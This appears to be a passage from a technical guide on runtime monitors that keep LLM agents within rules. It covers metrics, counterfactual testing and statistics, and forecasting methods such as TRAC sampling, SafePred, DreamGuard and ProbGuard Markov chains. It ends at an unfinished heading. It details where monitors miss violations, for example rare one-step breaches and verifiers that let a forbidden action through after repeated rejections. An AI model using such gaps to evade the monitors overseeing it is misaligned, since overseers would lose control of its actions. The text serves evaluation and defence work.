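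An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does very little. One agent tested by Levy and colleagues completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without violating a policy (CuP). They attribute this narrow gap to the agent seldom reaching the pages where policies apply. A study by He and colleagues gives a starker example, from 43 long tasks with files and documents. Adding AgentSpec's rules to GPT-5.4-mini raised the share of runs without a violation from 41.9% to 93.0%, but the number of completed tasks fell from five to one, and the agent broke a rule in that one.

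### Two monitors with the same violation rate

Suppose the shop tries two monitors on the same 200 tasks. Monitor A reminds the agent of the rule and lets it continue, while monitor B halts the run. The numbers are invented.

| | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, rules kept | 100 | 125 | 80 |
| Task completed, rule broken | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Task not completed, rules kept | 30 | 55 | 100 |
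| Task not completed, rule broken | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Violation rate | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Task success rate | 70% | 67.5% | 45% |
| Compliant success | 50% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Tasks lost per violation averted | | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The last row is the drop in completed tasks divided by the drop in runs with a violation. Both monitors reduce the number of runs with a violation from 70 to 20, but monitor A reduces completed tasks by 5, while monitor B reduces them by 50.

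Some of those 50 may not be losses. Under monitor B, the number of tasks completed with a violation fell by 30, and the shop may not want those completions. If only compliant successes count, monitor B loses 20 tasks, or 0.4 per violation prevented, and monitor A gains 25. This stricter count seems right for Rule 1, because a payment to a stranger is not a success worth keeping. Counting all completed tasks may be better for Rule 2, since the customer still gets her money, though a step late.

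The ratio of tasks lost to violations prevented is convenient, but it is unstable when a monitor prevents only a few violations. A negative value can mean either that task success rose or that violations did. The ratio also gives a fraud and a late payment equal weight. Reports that include it should also give the four underlying counts, which are the successful tasks and violations with and without the monitor. Even these counts show only net changes. Monitor A's loss of 5 tasks could mean that it disrupted 5 tasks, or that it disrupted 30 and rescued 25 that would otherwise have failed.

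Equal violation rates do occur in practice. He and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 114 retail tasks with no guardrail, with AgentSpec, and with NeMo Guardrails, which has a second language model judge each action. In each of the three setups, 90.4% of runs followed the rules. Compliant success was 34.2%, 32.5% and 28.1% respectively, but the highest and lowest differ by only seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

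### Counting violations that never happened

When a monitor stops the refund agent at step 4, nobody sees what the agent would have done at step 5. A gate leaves the least doubt that a violation was prevented, because the agent had already proposed the forbidden call. If the monitor acted on a forecast, the agent might have corrected itself without being stopped.

The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of violations prevented. Sah and colleagues tested a verifier, a language model that checks each proposed action and sends forbidden ones back for revision. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden proposals from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, yet the agent completed at most 0.6% of those tasks without a violation. If the verifier intercepts three forbidden proposals in a run but misses a fourth, the count rises by three and the run still contains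 a violation.

The most direct way to measure a monitor's effect is to run the same tasks with and without it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends shuffling the order of the runs so that conditions that drift over the day aren't mistaken for an effect of the monitor. The comparison gives an average effect but can't identify which violations the monitor prevented, because agents vary from run to run. Reddy and colleagues set their agent's randomness to zero and still saw small losses on tasks where no gate had fired.

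A live shop cannot run the same customer conversation both with and without the monitor. It can switch the monitor off for a random share of conversations, but then someone has to bear the violations it would have prevented. This is hard to justify when the violation is fraud, but easier when it is a late refund.

Replay from saved states is more precise. The tester saves the full state when an alarm fires, then continues from it many times, with the intervention in some runs and without it in others. If 7 of 10 runs without the intervention break a rule, and only 1 of 10 runs with it does, intervening at that alarm prevented about 0.6 violations. This method requires a simulated customer and a database that the tester can restore.

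τ²-bench checks a run by repeating its actions in a fresh copy of the database, which has no gates. This replay could have carried out cancellations that the gates had blocked, so Reddy and colleagues had to delete the rejected calls from the record first.

Existing logs are enough to measure an intervention's effect only when the intervention ends the run, because they can't show how an agent would have responded to a warning it never received. Sah and colleagues' verifier let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row. They used the logs to recalculate the results as if the verifier had halted the run instead. Halting would have affected 28 runs and lost one success.

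In silent mode, the monitor makes forecasts and logs alarms but does not act, so it can run with real customers without causing any tasks to fail. The logs show how many alarms preceded a violation, and by how many steps. Silent mode cannot establish whether a warning would have helped, and a real intervention may put the agent in a situation the silent data does not cover. A shop would do well to start with silent mode, but it still needs a test with the interventions switched on.

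With any of these methods, the labels used to count violations should not come from the monitor's own labeller. If that labeller mistakes a failed identity check for a successful one, the monitor allows the refund and the score shows no violation. Alamdari et al. avoided this by scoring TRAC's interventions with exact labels from the simulators. He et al. scored every system against the rules that their own system enforces, which nearly guarantees that their system scores zero violations.

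### What a monitor has to beat

The crudest monitor halts every run at the start. The agent then breaks neither of the shop's rules, because it takes no prohibited action and accepts no return, but it also completes no tasks. On the invented tasks, this monitor prevents 70 violations and loses 140 successes, or 2 tasks per violation prevented. Halting a random tenth of the runs gives the same ratio, since it removes, on average, a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the violations. Any monitor should lose fewer tasks per violation prevented than the agent's success rate divided by its violation rate, which is 2 here. Monitor B meets this minimal standard, losing 1.0 task per violation prevented.

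A stricter baseline makes the same kind of intervention equally often but at random moments, which tests whether the monitor's timing helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail its task, rather than whether it would break a rule. When the predicted risk was high, their software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, answered 57% of a set of 100 research questions correctly without intervention, 51% with the trained predictor, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. A two-point difference on 100 questions is well within chance, so the test gives no good evidence that the predictor's timing was better than random.

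Monitors also use computation that could go to the agent instead. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, enough for the plain agent to attempt every task twice. Vasudev and colleagues estimated how much each use of computation could raise success on the same questions. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail could raise it from 57.0% to 64.7%, and perfectly choosing the better of two complete runs could raise it to 68.0%. Both figures are upper limits, since no real system predicts or chooses perfectly. Choosing between complete runs also requires attempts that have no lasting effects. For example, a shop couldn't let the agent issue two real refunds and then keep the better one, but it could let the agent make both attempts on a copy of the database.

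### "No significant loss" is not "no loss"

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times and report that TRAC reduced violations "without significant degradation in task performance". They measured performance by a cumulative reward, but a plain success rate shows how little 40 runs can establish. Suppose the agent completes 24 of 40 tasks without the monitor and 24 of 40 with it. The standard error of the difference is

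√(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/40) ≈ 0.11

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, about 21 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with no loss at all. It is also compatible with a loss of 21 points, about a third of the tasks the agent used to complete. Even a drop from 24 successes to 16 would not count as statistically significant.

To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, each condition needs

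n = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 740 runs

if the two conditions use unrelated tasks. Few tests of agent monitors come close to that.

Showing "no meaningful loss" requires a different test, called a non-inferiority test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then accepts the monitor only if the 95% interval for the change in task success rules out a larger loss. With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval must lie above −5, so an interval from −21 to +21 fails. An interval from −4.5 to −1.5 passes, although it shows a real loss, because that loss is within the margin.

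The tester has to set the margin before seeing the data, or they can choose one that the result meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) and *CoVeR* (2026), which test cheaper ways of running other AI systems, both set theirs at 2 points in advance. Setting a margin in advance is still rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin set beforehand. For a monitor, the margin can be based on how many completed tasks the shop would give up to prevent violations. If the shop expects the monitor to prevent 25 violations per 100 tasks, and would give up one completed task to prevent five violations, it can accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points in task success.

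A sample of 740 runs per condition is too small for that test. With an interval of 5 points either way, a harmless monitor passes only if it does at least as well as no monitor in the sample, which happens about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 1,500 runs per condition.

### What pairing saves

Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces these numbers, because only the tasks whose outcome changes add to the uncertainty. If a share d of tasks changes outcome, in either direction, the number of tasks needed for an interval of 5 points either way is roughly

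n = d × (1.96/0.05)²

With d at 20%, that is about 310 tasks instead of 740 per condition. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses the exact McNemar test for such comparisons, which checks whether more tasks changed in one direction than chance would explain.

Singh found that pairing reduced the required sample by a factor of between 2.3 and 14.7 for compressed models. The reduction is probably smaller for agents, because repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently. Reddy and colleagues' unmonitored agent succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts, and in both of two attempts 16.8% of the time. Two runs on the same task therefore end differently 2 × (29.6 − 16.8) = 25.6% of the time, even without a gate. Runs on two unrelated tasks would end differently about 42% of the time, so pairing reduces the required sample by a factor of only about 1.6.

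Replaying runs from saved states works better because the two branches are identical up to the alarm, and a run without an alarm counts as unchanged. If the monitor raises an alarm in 20% of runs and half of those end differently, d is 10% and about 155 tasks are enough.

Repeating the same tasks many times can add little precision. In Reddy and colleagues' airline experiment, the 95% interval for the gain from the gates ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points with five runs per task. In the repeat, with 15 runs per task, it was just as wide, from 4.1 to 21.3. The effect varied so much between tasks that most of the uncertainty came from having only 50 of them. Krishnamachari warns against counting repeated observations of one case as independent evidence, an error known as pseudoreplication. A team that wants a narrower interval needs to test more kinds of customer request.

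Those requests should also resemble its real traffic. The same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had picked because they had many of the target violations.

### Costs outside the success rate

Two monitors with identical success rates can differ widely in what they cost to run. On the airline tasks, Sah and colleagues compared a plain agent using GLM-4-9B, another small open model, with a version that added a planner and a verifier:

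| Tokens per run | Plain agent | With planner and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58,300 | 130,200 |
| Median | 42,700 | 81,100 |
| 95th percentile | 129,000 | 355,000 |

The mean determines the bill, the median describes a typical run, and the 95th percentile shows what happens when the agent and the verifier keep disagreeing. The planner causes some of the increase, and a tester could measure its share by running it without the verifier.

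Dividing the cost per task by the compliant success rate gives the cost per compliant success. In He and colleagues' airline test, GPT-5.4-mini's cost per task rose from $0.031 alone to $0.032 with AgentSpec, while its compliant success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The cost per compliant success therefore fell from about $0.091 to $0.064.

Evaluations should report delay the same way as token use, but in seconds, with the runs that had an intervention listed separately. Otherwise, a monitor that rarely intervenes but delays some customers by a minute will look fast on average.

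Benchmarks tend to leave out the human attention a monitor requires. In Levy and colleagues' tests, a simulated user approves every request for confirmation, so a monitor that asked before each step would lose no points. In a shop, somebody has to answer each request. At the false-alarm rate in the AEGIS test, 50,000 harmless calls a day would produce 600 needless requests for approval. A fair test reports the number of requests per 100 tasks, the minutes people spend on them and the share they approve. People who approve nearly every request will probably stop reading them. Runs that the monitor hands over to a person should be reported separately, because counting them as successes credits the agent with work that an employee did.

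## Estimating risk by sampling the agent's next steps

The most direct way to forecast an agent's behaviour is to run it several times from the same point and count how often it breaks a rule. Alamdari and colleagues do this in the extended version of TRAC. Unlike Pandya and colleagues' learned filter, this method needs no training or simulator. It also works with a rented model, because it only needs more answers from the model. But each forecast takes many model calls, and a forecast from few samples is imprecise.

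### The algorithm

The shop chooses the horizon k, the number of continuations m and the threshold τ. Before every action, the monitor then goes through these steps:

1. It copies the history and has the agent continue it for k steps, m times over.
2. It labels every sampled step and progresses the rule through each continuation.
3. It takes the share of continuations that contain a violation as the predicted risk.
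4. The agent proposes its actual next action. If the predicted risk is below τ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor may rewrite the agent's input, and it replaces the action with one from a substitute model, which can be the same model with the new input.
5. The monitor labels the action taken, progresses the rule and reports the verdict. After *violated* or *satisfied*, it puts the original rule back and carries on.

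Take the refund agent that accepted a return at step 3 and has until step 8 to pay. After step 5 it has not paid, and what remains of Rule 2 is D₃, a refund within the next three steps. With a horizon of three and five continuations, the monitor might see this:

| Continuation | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up a second order | issues the refund | says goodbye | kept |
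| 2 | suggests a replacement | asks about sizes | says goodbye | violated |
| 3 | issues the refund | confirms by message | says goodbye | kept |
| 4 | explains delivery times | looks up a second order | suggests a replacement | violated |
| 5 | suggests a replacement | describes the replacement | asks for a decision | violated |

The predicted risk is 3/5, or 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor intervenes at step 6.

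The published algorithm makes its forecast before the agent proposes an action, so the forecast describes what the agent tends to do from that point rather than what it is about to do. If the agent's real proposal at step 6 was the refund, the monitor discards it and prompts the agent again. The reverse error, allowing a forbidden action, is worse. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of paying a refund before the identity check. That risk is below the threshold, so the algorithm allows the forbidden refund when the agent does propose it. A shop that used TRAC for Rule 2 would still want a gate for Rule 1.

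The algorithm also never makes a new forecast for the replacement action, so it doesn't check whether the intervention raises the predicted risk. Under the definition of an intervening monitor, an intervention must not raise that risk.

The reset in the last step lets the monitor count repeated breaches and recover from a labeller's mistake, but it also erases the run's history. If the agent misses the deadline at step 8, the monitor reports a violation and restores the original Rule 2, which doesn't mention the unpaid return. From then on the monitor shows no refund outstanding, although the customer is still waiting. With Rule 1, the reset can create a false breach. A successful identity check at step 2 satisfies the rule, so the monitor restores the original. A proper refund at step 6 then counts as a violation because no check has succeeded since the reset. The labeller can avoid this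 by marking *confirmed* as true at every step after the check.

### How many continuations a forecast needs

If the true risk is p, the chance that none of m continuations contains a violation is (1 − p)ᵐ. With five continuations and a risk of 10%, this chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| True risk | Missed by 5 continuations | Missed by 20 | Missed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
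| 10% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | practically never |

If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, the monitor must sample 29 continuations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the agent's chance is 1%, the monitor must sample 299. Sampling is therefore worst at finding rare violations, which may be the most harmful.

Five sampled continuations can only give risk estimates in steps of 20 percentage points. With a threshold of either 50% or 60%, the monitor therefore intervenes when at least three of the five break a rule. It then intervenes 16% of the time when the true risk is 30%, and fails to intervene 16% of the time when the true risk is 70%.

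The monitor forecasts again before every action, which helps when a danger persists. If the risk stays at 10% for three steps in a row, the chance that all 15 continuations miss it is 21%. But some violations take only one step, so the monitor has only one forecast in which to catch them.

### What the forecasts cost

Each forecast takes m × k model calls. With five continuations of three steps, the monitor makes 15 calls before each action, so a 20-step run takes 320 calls instead of 20. With 29 continuations, it takes 1,760. If a language model also labels the sampled steps, the monitor needs at least one more call for each, unless the model labels several steps in one call.

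The delay grows more slowly than the cost of the calls because the monitor can sample the continuations in parallel. The steps within each continuation must run in order, so if a call takes two seconds, a three-step forecast delays every action by about six seconds, whether it uses 5 continuations or 29.

A shop could skip many of these forecasts. After the agent accepts a return at step 3, Rule 2 cannot fail before step 8 under the remaining formula, so a three-step forecast is pointless until after step 5. Once the refund has gone through, the shop needs no forecast for Rule 2 until another return is possible.

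### Sampled futures without a customer

To make sampling several steps practical, Alamdari and colleagues leave the agent's future inputs empty, so the customer never answers and no tool returns a result. The forecast therefore measures risk as if the agent received no new information.

In the refund example's table, a refund call counted as a refund. The stricter definition of *refunded* requires the payment to go through, but the payment service never responds in a sampled continuation. A labeller using that definition would therefore find a violation in all five continuations and put the risk at 100%, even for an agent that always pays at once. Counting the attempt as a refund avoids this problem but ignores declined payments.

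The case of the customer with the coat is even harder to forecast. Whether the agent can keep both rules depends on whether she can read the code, and sampling only the agent's next steps can't show that. In the samples, the agent gets no reply after sending the code, so it may wait, send the code again or carry on as if she had answered. A shop could have a second language model play the customer and the tools, but the forecast would then depend on how realistic that model is.

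The sampled agent also behaves more randomly than the real one. In the experiments, the agent acted at a temperature of 0.2, while the monitor sampled continuations at 0.8. A language model picks a word with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature, so a lower temperature makes it pick its highest-scoring words more often. If one word decides between two actions, the odds at 0.2 are the odds at 0.8 raised to the fourth power. A violation that appears in one sampled continuation out of five has odds of 1 to 4, so the real agent's odds of committing it are 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. Sampling can also understate the risk, because a sampled risk of 80% corresponds to a real risk of about 99.6%.

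This conversion is only a rough guide because real actions take many words, but it shows that a predicted risk of 20% may not mean that the agent breaks the rule one time in five. The higher temperature also has an advantage, because five continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.2 might be nearly identical and give the monitor little more information than one.

### Three interventions

The experiment tested three responses to a high forecast.

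**Resampling** draws five candidate actions from the agent and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can only choose from the actions the agent proposes. Suppose the deadline has come and a refund is the only acceptable action. If the agent proposes a refund in 20% of draws, five candidates will include one 67% of the time, but this falls to 23% if the agent proposes it in only 5% of draws. Comparing the candidates can also take many calls. If the monitor samples five continuations for each candidate, with two further steps in each, the choice takes 55 calls, including the five that produce the candidates.

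**Injecting** adds the remaining obligation to the agent's prompt in plain English, after an instruction to pay attention and double-check. For example, the refund agent might read that it must issue a refund within the next three steps. The agents in the experiment already saw all the rules at every step, so the injected text only added which rule was at risk of being broken and what it still required. Injecting needs only one extra call after the forecast.

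**Switching** takes the next action from a copy of the same model that is given the past actions and the rules but not the task. The paper describes this as substituting a safer model, although only the prompt is different. Switching should work well when a rule requires a particular action, such as issuing an overdue refund. When a rule only forbids something, almost any harmless action complies, and nothing in the copy's prompt favors a useful one. The copy is also likely to misinterpret a rule in the same way as the original.

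Resampling draws its candidates at a temperature of 0.8, while the unmonitored agent acts at 0.2. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing among candidates from the effect of more random behaviour.

### The experiment in three text environments

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per environment, with a horizon of three steps. In the truck problem, the agent delivered five packages. In the cooking game, TextWorld, it found four or five ingredients, cut them, prepared a meal and ate it. In the simulated laboratory, ScienceWorld, it mixed paints to make green, and one of the rules barred it from handling the yellow paint directly.

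The researchers picked models that could follow the task but still broke rules fairly often. That is reasonable for a first test, since a reduction in violations is hard to measure when they are rare. But the choice also favours the method, because with an agent that rarely breaks rules, there is less to prevent and the monitor needs to sample more continuations to predict a violation.

In every pairing of a model with an environment, at least one of the three interventions lowered the violation rate, by an amount that varied with the model and environment. This result is weaker than it sounds because the best intervention could be a different one each time. Even if none of the three had any effect, at least one would beat the baseline by luck in about three pairings out of four. Luck is unlikely to explain a reduction in every pairing. But anyone deploying an agent has to choose an intervention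 beforehand, and the researchers do not recommend one over the others in their account of the results.

Each rule in the truck problem forbids a particular next action, such as delivering package 1 before package 2, so a gate with correct labels could have enforced them all without a forecast. Nine of the fifteen distinct rules also restate how loading works, for instance that a package can't go into an occupied part of the truck. Preventing violations of those nine probably helps the agent finish the job, which may not be true of a shop's rules.

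ScienceWorld provides a better example of where forecasting could help. One rule says that an agent that opens a door must go through it at the next step. Another keeps the agent out of the bedroom, the workshop and the greenhouse. Opening the bedroom door breaks neither rule, but every possible next action then breaks one of them, as with the customer's coat. A gate would let the agent open the door. A three-step forecast could catch the problem before the agent does so, if some of the continuations include opening the door.

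The experiment did not include a gate, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. It also had no version that intervened equally often at random moments, so it cannot rule out that a reminder in the prompt works well whenever it comes.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the monitor used the simulators' exact labels, as the scoring did, or labels from a language model. This could matter a great deal in the truck problem, where language models got about one label in five wrong. The simulator never carried out the actions in the sampled continuations, so it has no true state to take labels from unless the software runs a copy of it for every continuation.

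### Was task performance preserved?

The paper's claims about task performance vary in strength, from fewer violations "without sacrificing task performance" in the list of takeaways, to "largely preserving" it in the abstract, to interventions that "do not necessarily lead to significant degradation in task performance" in the appendix, which presents the rewards. The appendix wording is compatible with a significant loss in some pairings. *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, claims lower violation rates in its abstract and makes no claim about performance.

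The researchers scaled the cumulative reward from 0 to 1. The agent earns reward for each delivered package in the truck problem and for progress toward the goal in the other two environments. An agent that delivers four packages out of five scores well without completing the task. A refund agent at the shop would also make good progress if it looked up the order, confirmed the customer's identity and accepted the return without ever paying the refund.

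Forty runs are as few for rewards as for success rates. If rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is an assumption, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3²/40) ≈ 0.13

either way. In the truck problem, that is about two thirds of a package per run, and the researchers did not run a non-inferiority test to rule out a loss of that size.

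Average violations and average rewards also don't measure how often the agent succeeded without breaking the rules, since the runs that kept the rules may have been the ones that got little done. The experiment supports the claim that TRAC's interventions reduce violations in these environments. The evidence that they do so with little loss of task success is much weaker, though the claim is plausible, especially for the truck rules that help the agent anyway.

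### Predicting how the world responds

A world model predicts what an action will change, so it can supply the replies that TRAC's continuations lack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in this role in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, following the design of an earlier guardrail, SafePred. In SafePred, a language model reads the history and the proposed action, then predicts the immediate result and summarises the risks that could follow in one answer, rather than by sampling many continuations.

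In the strictest version, the guardrail checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. The same model was usually both agent and predictor. The table shows scores without and with this guardrail. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column reports a measure close to compliant success.

| Agent | Safety, office tasks | Completion, office tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
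|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Safety on office tasks rose for all four agents, but completion fell for three. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly gained. The percentages for Qwen are consistent with a set of 161 tasks, and at that size a change of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. Average token use rose to 6.3 times the original on office tasks and 3.2 times on household tasks.

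Zhao and colleagues also let the agents decide when to ask for a forecast. On office tasks, the agents asked in 25% to 47% of runs. A forecast usually changed the next action, but it corrected an unsafe one in at most 20% of the cases the researchers counted, and never for GPT-5.6 Terra. On household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never asked. TRAC's injected reminder doesn't depend on the agent asking for it.

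Predicting violations further ahead was also a problem. On recorded runs, the researchers had models predict whether an action up to six steps ahead would break a rule. Beyond the first action, several models caught a much smaller share of the violations, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because most actions are harmless and a prediction of "no violation" is usually right. Evaluating the forecasts by accuracy alone would therefore miss the decline.

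The researchers altered the forecasts to find out what they contributed, using Qwen as the agent. When the guardrail blocked the same kinds of action but gave an irrelevant explanation, safety was 3.5 points higher than with the real explanation and completion was 10.5 points lower. This helps answer whether an agent recovers because of the block or because of the reason given with it, which the results from Reddy and colleagues' gates left open. Here the block seems to have been enough for safety, while the explanation helped the agent finish the task. This supports telling the refund agent exactly what remains of Rule 2.

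Reversing the forecasts, so that the guardrail blocked actions it predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky, gave a safety score of 90.1, higher than with the unreversed forecasts. Completion fell to 13.7, and the agent got so little done that it had few chances to break a rule.

The researchers then replaced the predicted result of each proposed action with the actual result, which they obtained by running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7 and completion was 78.3. Neither was better than with predicted results, perhaps because the remaining violations depended on what the agent did later.

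### Forecasting without fresh samples

A system can also do the heavy computation before the agent starts. *DreamGuard*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), trains a small neural network on recorded runs. The network keeps a compact numerical summary of the current run and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From that prediction, it estimates the risk that the action itself does harm and the risk that harm is approaching. For the second risk, the training data give the step just before a hazard a value of 1 and earlier steps smaller values, up to a set distance.

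A DreamGuard check took 25 milliseconds on average, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. On held-out runs from the same dataset as its training data, DreamGuard raised the alarm before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, 3.6 steps ahead on average, and gave false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. Those percentages match 26 out of 27 and 1 out of 27, so the test set was probably very small. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, the false alarm rate rose to between 9.8% and 29.4%. On one of them, a set of security tasks, DreamGuard raised the alarm before the hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

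With GPT-5.1 as a live agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%, the best combination of the guardrails tested. It can hold or block an action but doesn't suggest another. Lin and colleagues note that revising the action could disrupt tasks less.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) keeps the sampling but moves it into training. For an unfinished piece of text, it samples M continuations, scores each completed text with an existing safety classifier, and averages the scores:

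target = (1/M) × Σⱼ score of continuation j

A model trained on these targets can estimate the risk without sampling at runtime. The average is a better target than the single observed outcome, because a text that usually continues harmlessly gets a low value even if the observed continuation was harmful. The method is for streamed text, and for the refund agent, the training continuations would also need responses from a customer and a payment service. A simulated customer that is too slow for live use could be good enough for training.

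The forecast that takes the least computation is a table lookup. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor classifies the agent's current state and looks up the probability of a violation, which they report takes less than 0.001 milliseconds. That figure can't include the 15% of steps for which the classifier has to call a language model. The probabilities in the table come from past runs, so the monitor never has to sample the agent's next steps.

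## Estimating risk from a model of past runs

Like Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, ProbGuard bases its forecasts on past runs. The AgentSpec team developed it with Jiali Wei and published it in 2026. ProbGuard turns the runs into a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. While the agent works, the monitor identifies the current state, looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

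A higher threshold is therefore stricter. At 0.9 the monitor intervenes when the risk exceeds 10%, and at 0.3 only when it exceeds 70%. The version posted in 2025 as Pro2Guard set its threshold on the risk instead, so a lower number was stricter. All thresholds below use the current version's definition.

### Describing a kitchen with three questions

Suppose a household robot has to heat soup on a stove, and the rule is that it must not leave the kitchen while the stove is on. A full description of the kitchen would include the position of every object, so hardly any two runs would share a state. ProbGuard keeps only a few predicates, or yes-or-no questions, that matter for the rule. Three are enough here: whether the stove is on, whether the robot has heated the soup, and whether the robot is in the kitchen.

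Each combination of answers is an abstract state. With k predicates there are up to 2ᵏ of them, so twenty predicates would allow about a million. The stove needs only five, if the two unsafe combinations count as one:

| State | Stove | Soup | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | off | not heated | in the kitchen |
| Cooking | on | not heated | in the kitchen |
| Heated | on | heated | in the kitchen |
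| Done | off | heated | in the kitchen |
| Unsafe | on | either | elsewhere |

An engineer chooses the predicates by reading the rule. For a rule against putting a fork in a running microwave, the model includes only what the object is, where it is and whether the microwave is on.

### Counting transitions

Suppose 30 recorded runs contain the following transitions, not counting steps where the state stayed the same. The numbers are invented, and a dash marks a transition that cannot happen.

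| From | To Start | To Cooking | To Heated | To Done | To Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 40 | – | – | – |
| Cooking | 10 | – | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Heated | – | – | – | 9 | 6 |

The robot switched the stove on 40 times in 30 runs because 10 times it switched the stove off to look for something, then switched it back on. Of the 30 runs, 24 finished safely and 6 did not.

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. From Heated, for example, the robot finishes safely 60% of the time and walks out 40% of the time. The zero in the Cooking row is a problem because it would mean that the robot can never walk out while the soup is still cold, and 40 cases are too few to show that.

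The usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. If ProbGuard did this for every transition, its model would assign a small probability to the robot going from Start to Done without turning on the stove. An engineer therefore specifies which transitions are possible, and ProbGuard smooths only those. With a constant of 1, the Cooking row becomes 11, 16, 16 and 1 out of 44, which gives a 2.3% chance of moving straight to Unsafe.

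If the engineer's list wrongly rules out a transition, ProbGuard gives that transition a probability of zero and discards any examples of it in the recorded runs.

### The probability of never reaching the unsafe state

Let h(s) be the probability that a run now in state s never reaches Unsafe. It is 1 for Done and 0 for Unsafe. For any other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

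h(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × h(s′)

With the unsmoothed counts, the calculation for the stove is short:

- h(Heated) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- h(Start) = h(Cooking), since the robot always goes from Start to Cooking
- h(Cooking) = 0.25 × h(Start) + 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.25 × h(Cooking) + 0.6

The last line gives h(Cooking) = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Smoothing lowers the values slightly, to 0.77 for Start and Cooking and 0.59 for Heated.

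Larger chains need a computer, but the method is the same. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which uses such chains to estimate how reliably agents finish their tasks, gives the solution in matrix form. In the notation used here it is

h = (I − Q)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix, Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and r holds the probability of finishing safely at the next step from each of them.

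With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor lets the robot cook and intervenes once the soup is hot and the stove is still on, which is a good moment for a reminder. With 0.9, it intervenes in every run before the robot has done anything, and with 0.5 it never intervenes in time. Any threshold between 0.59 and 0.77 produces the same behaviour as 0.7, because a model with so few states can produce only a few different risk estimates.

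The forecast covers the rest of the run, while TRAC's continuations in the experiments covered three steps. The longer forecast could help with the customer who cannot read the code for her coat return. If the model had a predicate for an unread code, and agents in past runs had often accepted returns with the code unread and then missed the deadline, the monitor would detect the risk before the agent accepted the return.

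### Turning a deadline into an unsafe state

A Markov chain does not track how long the agent has been in a state, which causes trouble with Rule 2, under which the shop's agent must pay a refund within five steps of accepting a return. Suppose that in past runs, an agent that owed a refund paid it at the next step 40% of the time. A model with a single state called "refund owed" would leave that state with probability 0.4 and stay in it with probability 0.6. In this model the agent is certain to pay eventually, so the estimated risk is zero, even though the payment may come at step 20.

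The solution is to put the countdown into the state. Formula progression already supplies one, since what remains of Rule 2 runs from D₅ down to D₁ and then to false. Each of these becomes a state, and "false" is the unsafe one. If the agent still pays 40% of the time at each step, the probability of a refund in time with n steps left is 1 − 0.6ⁿ:

| Steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
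| Probability of a refund in time | 92% | 87% | 78% | 64% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would intervene when two steps are left.

This makes the model larger. One state has become five, and every other predicate that matters while a refund is due can double that number again. Long deadlines make the model unmanageably large. Some of the traffic laws in ProbGuard's driving tests also have deadlines, such as slowing almost to a stop within two time frames when the light turns yellow at a stop line. The 2025 version handled these with a predicate that recorded whether the car had broken the law in the last 100 time frames. That creates an unsafe state, but the states before it don't record how much time is left.

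### Warnings in simulated driving

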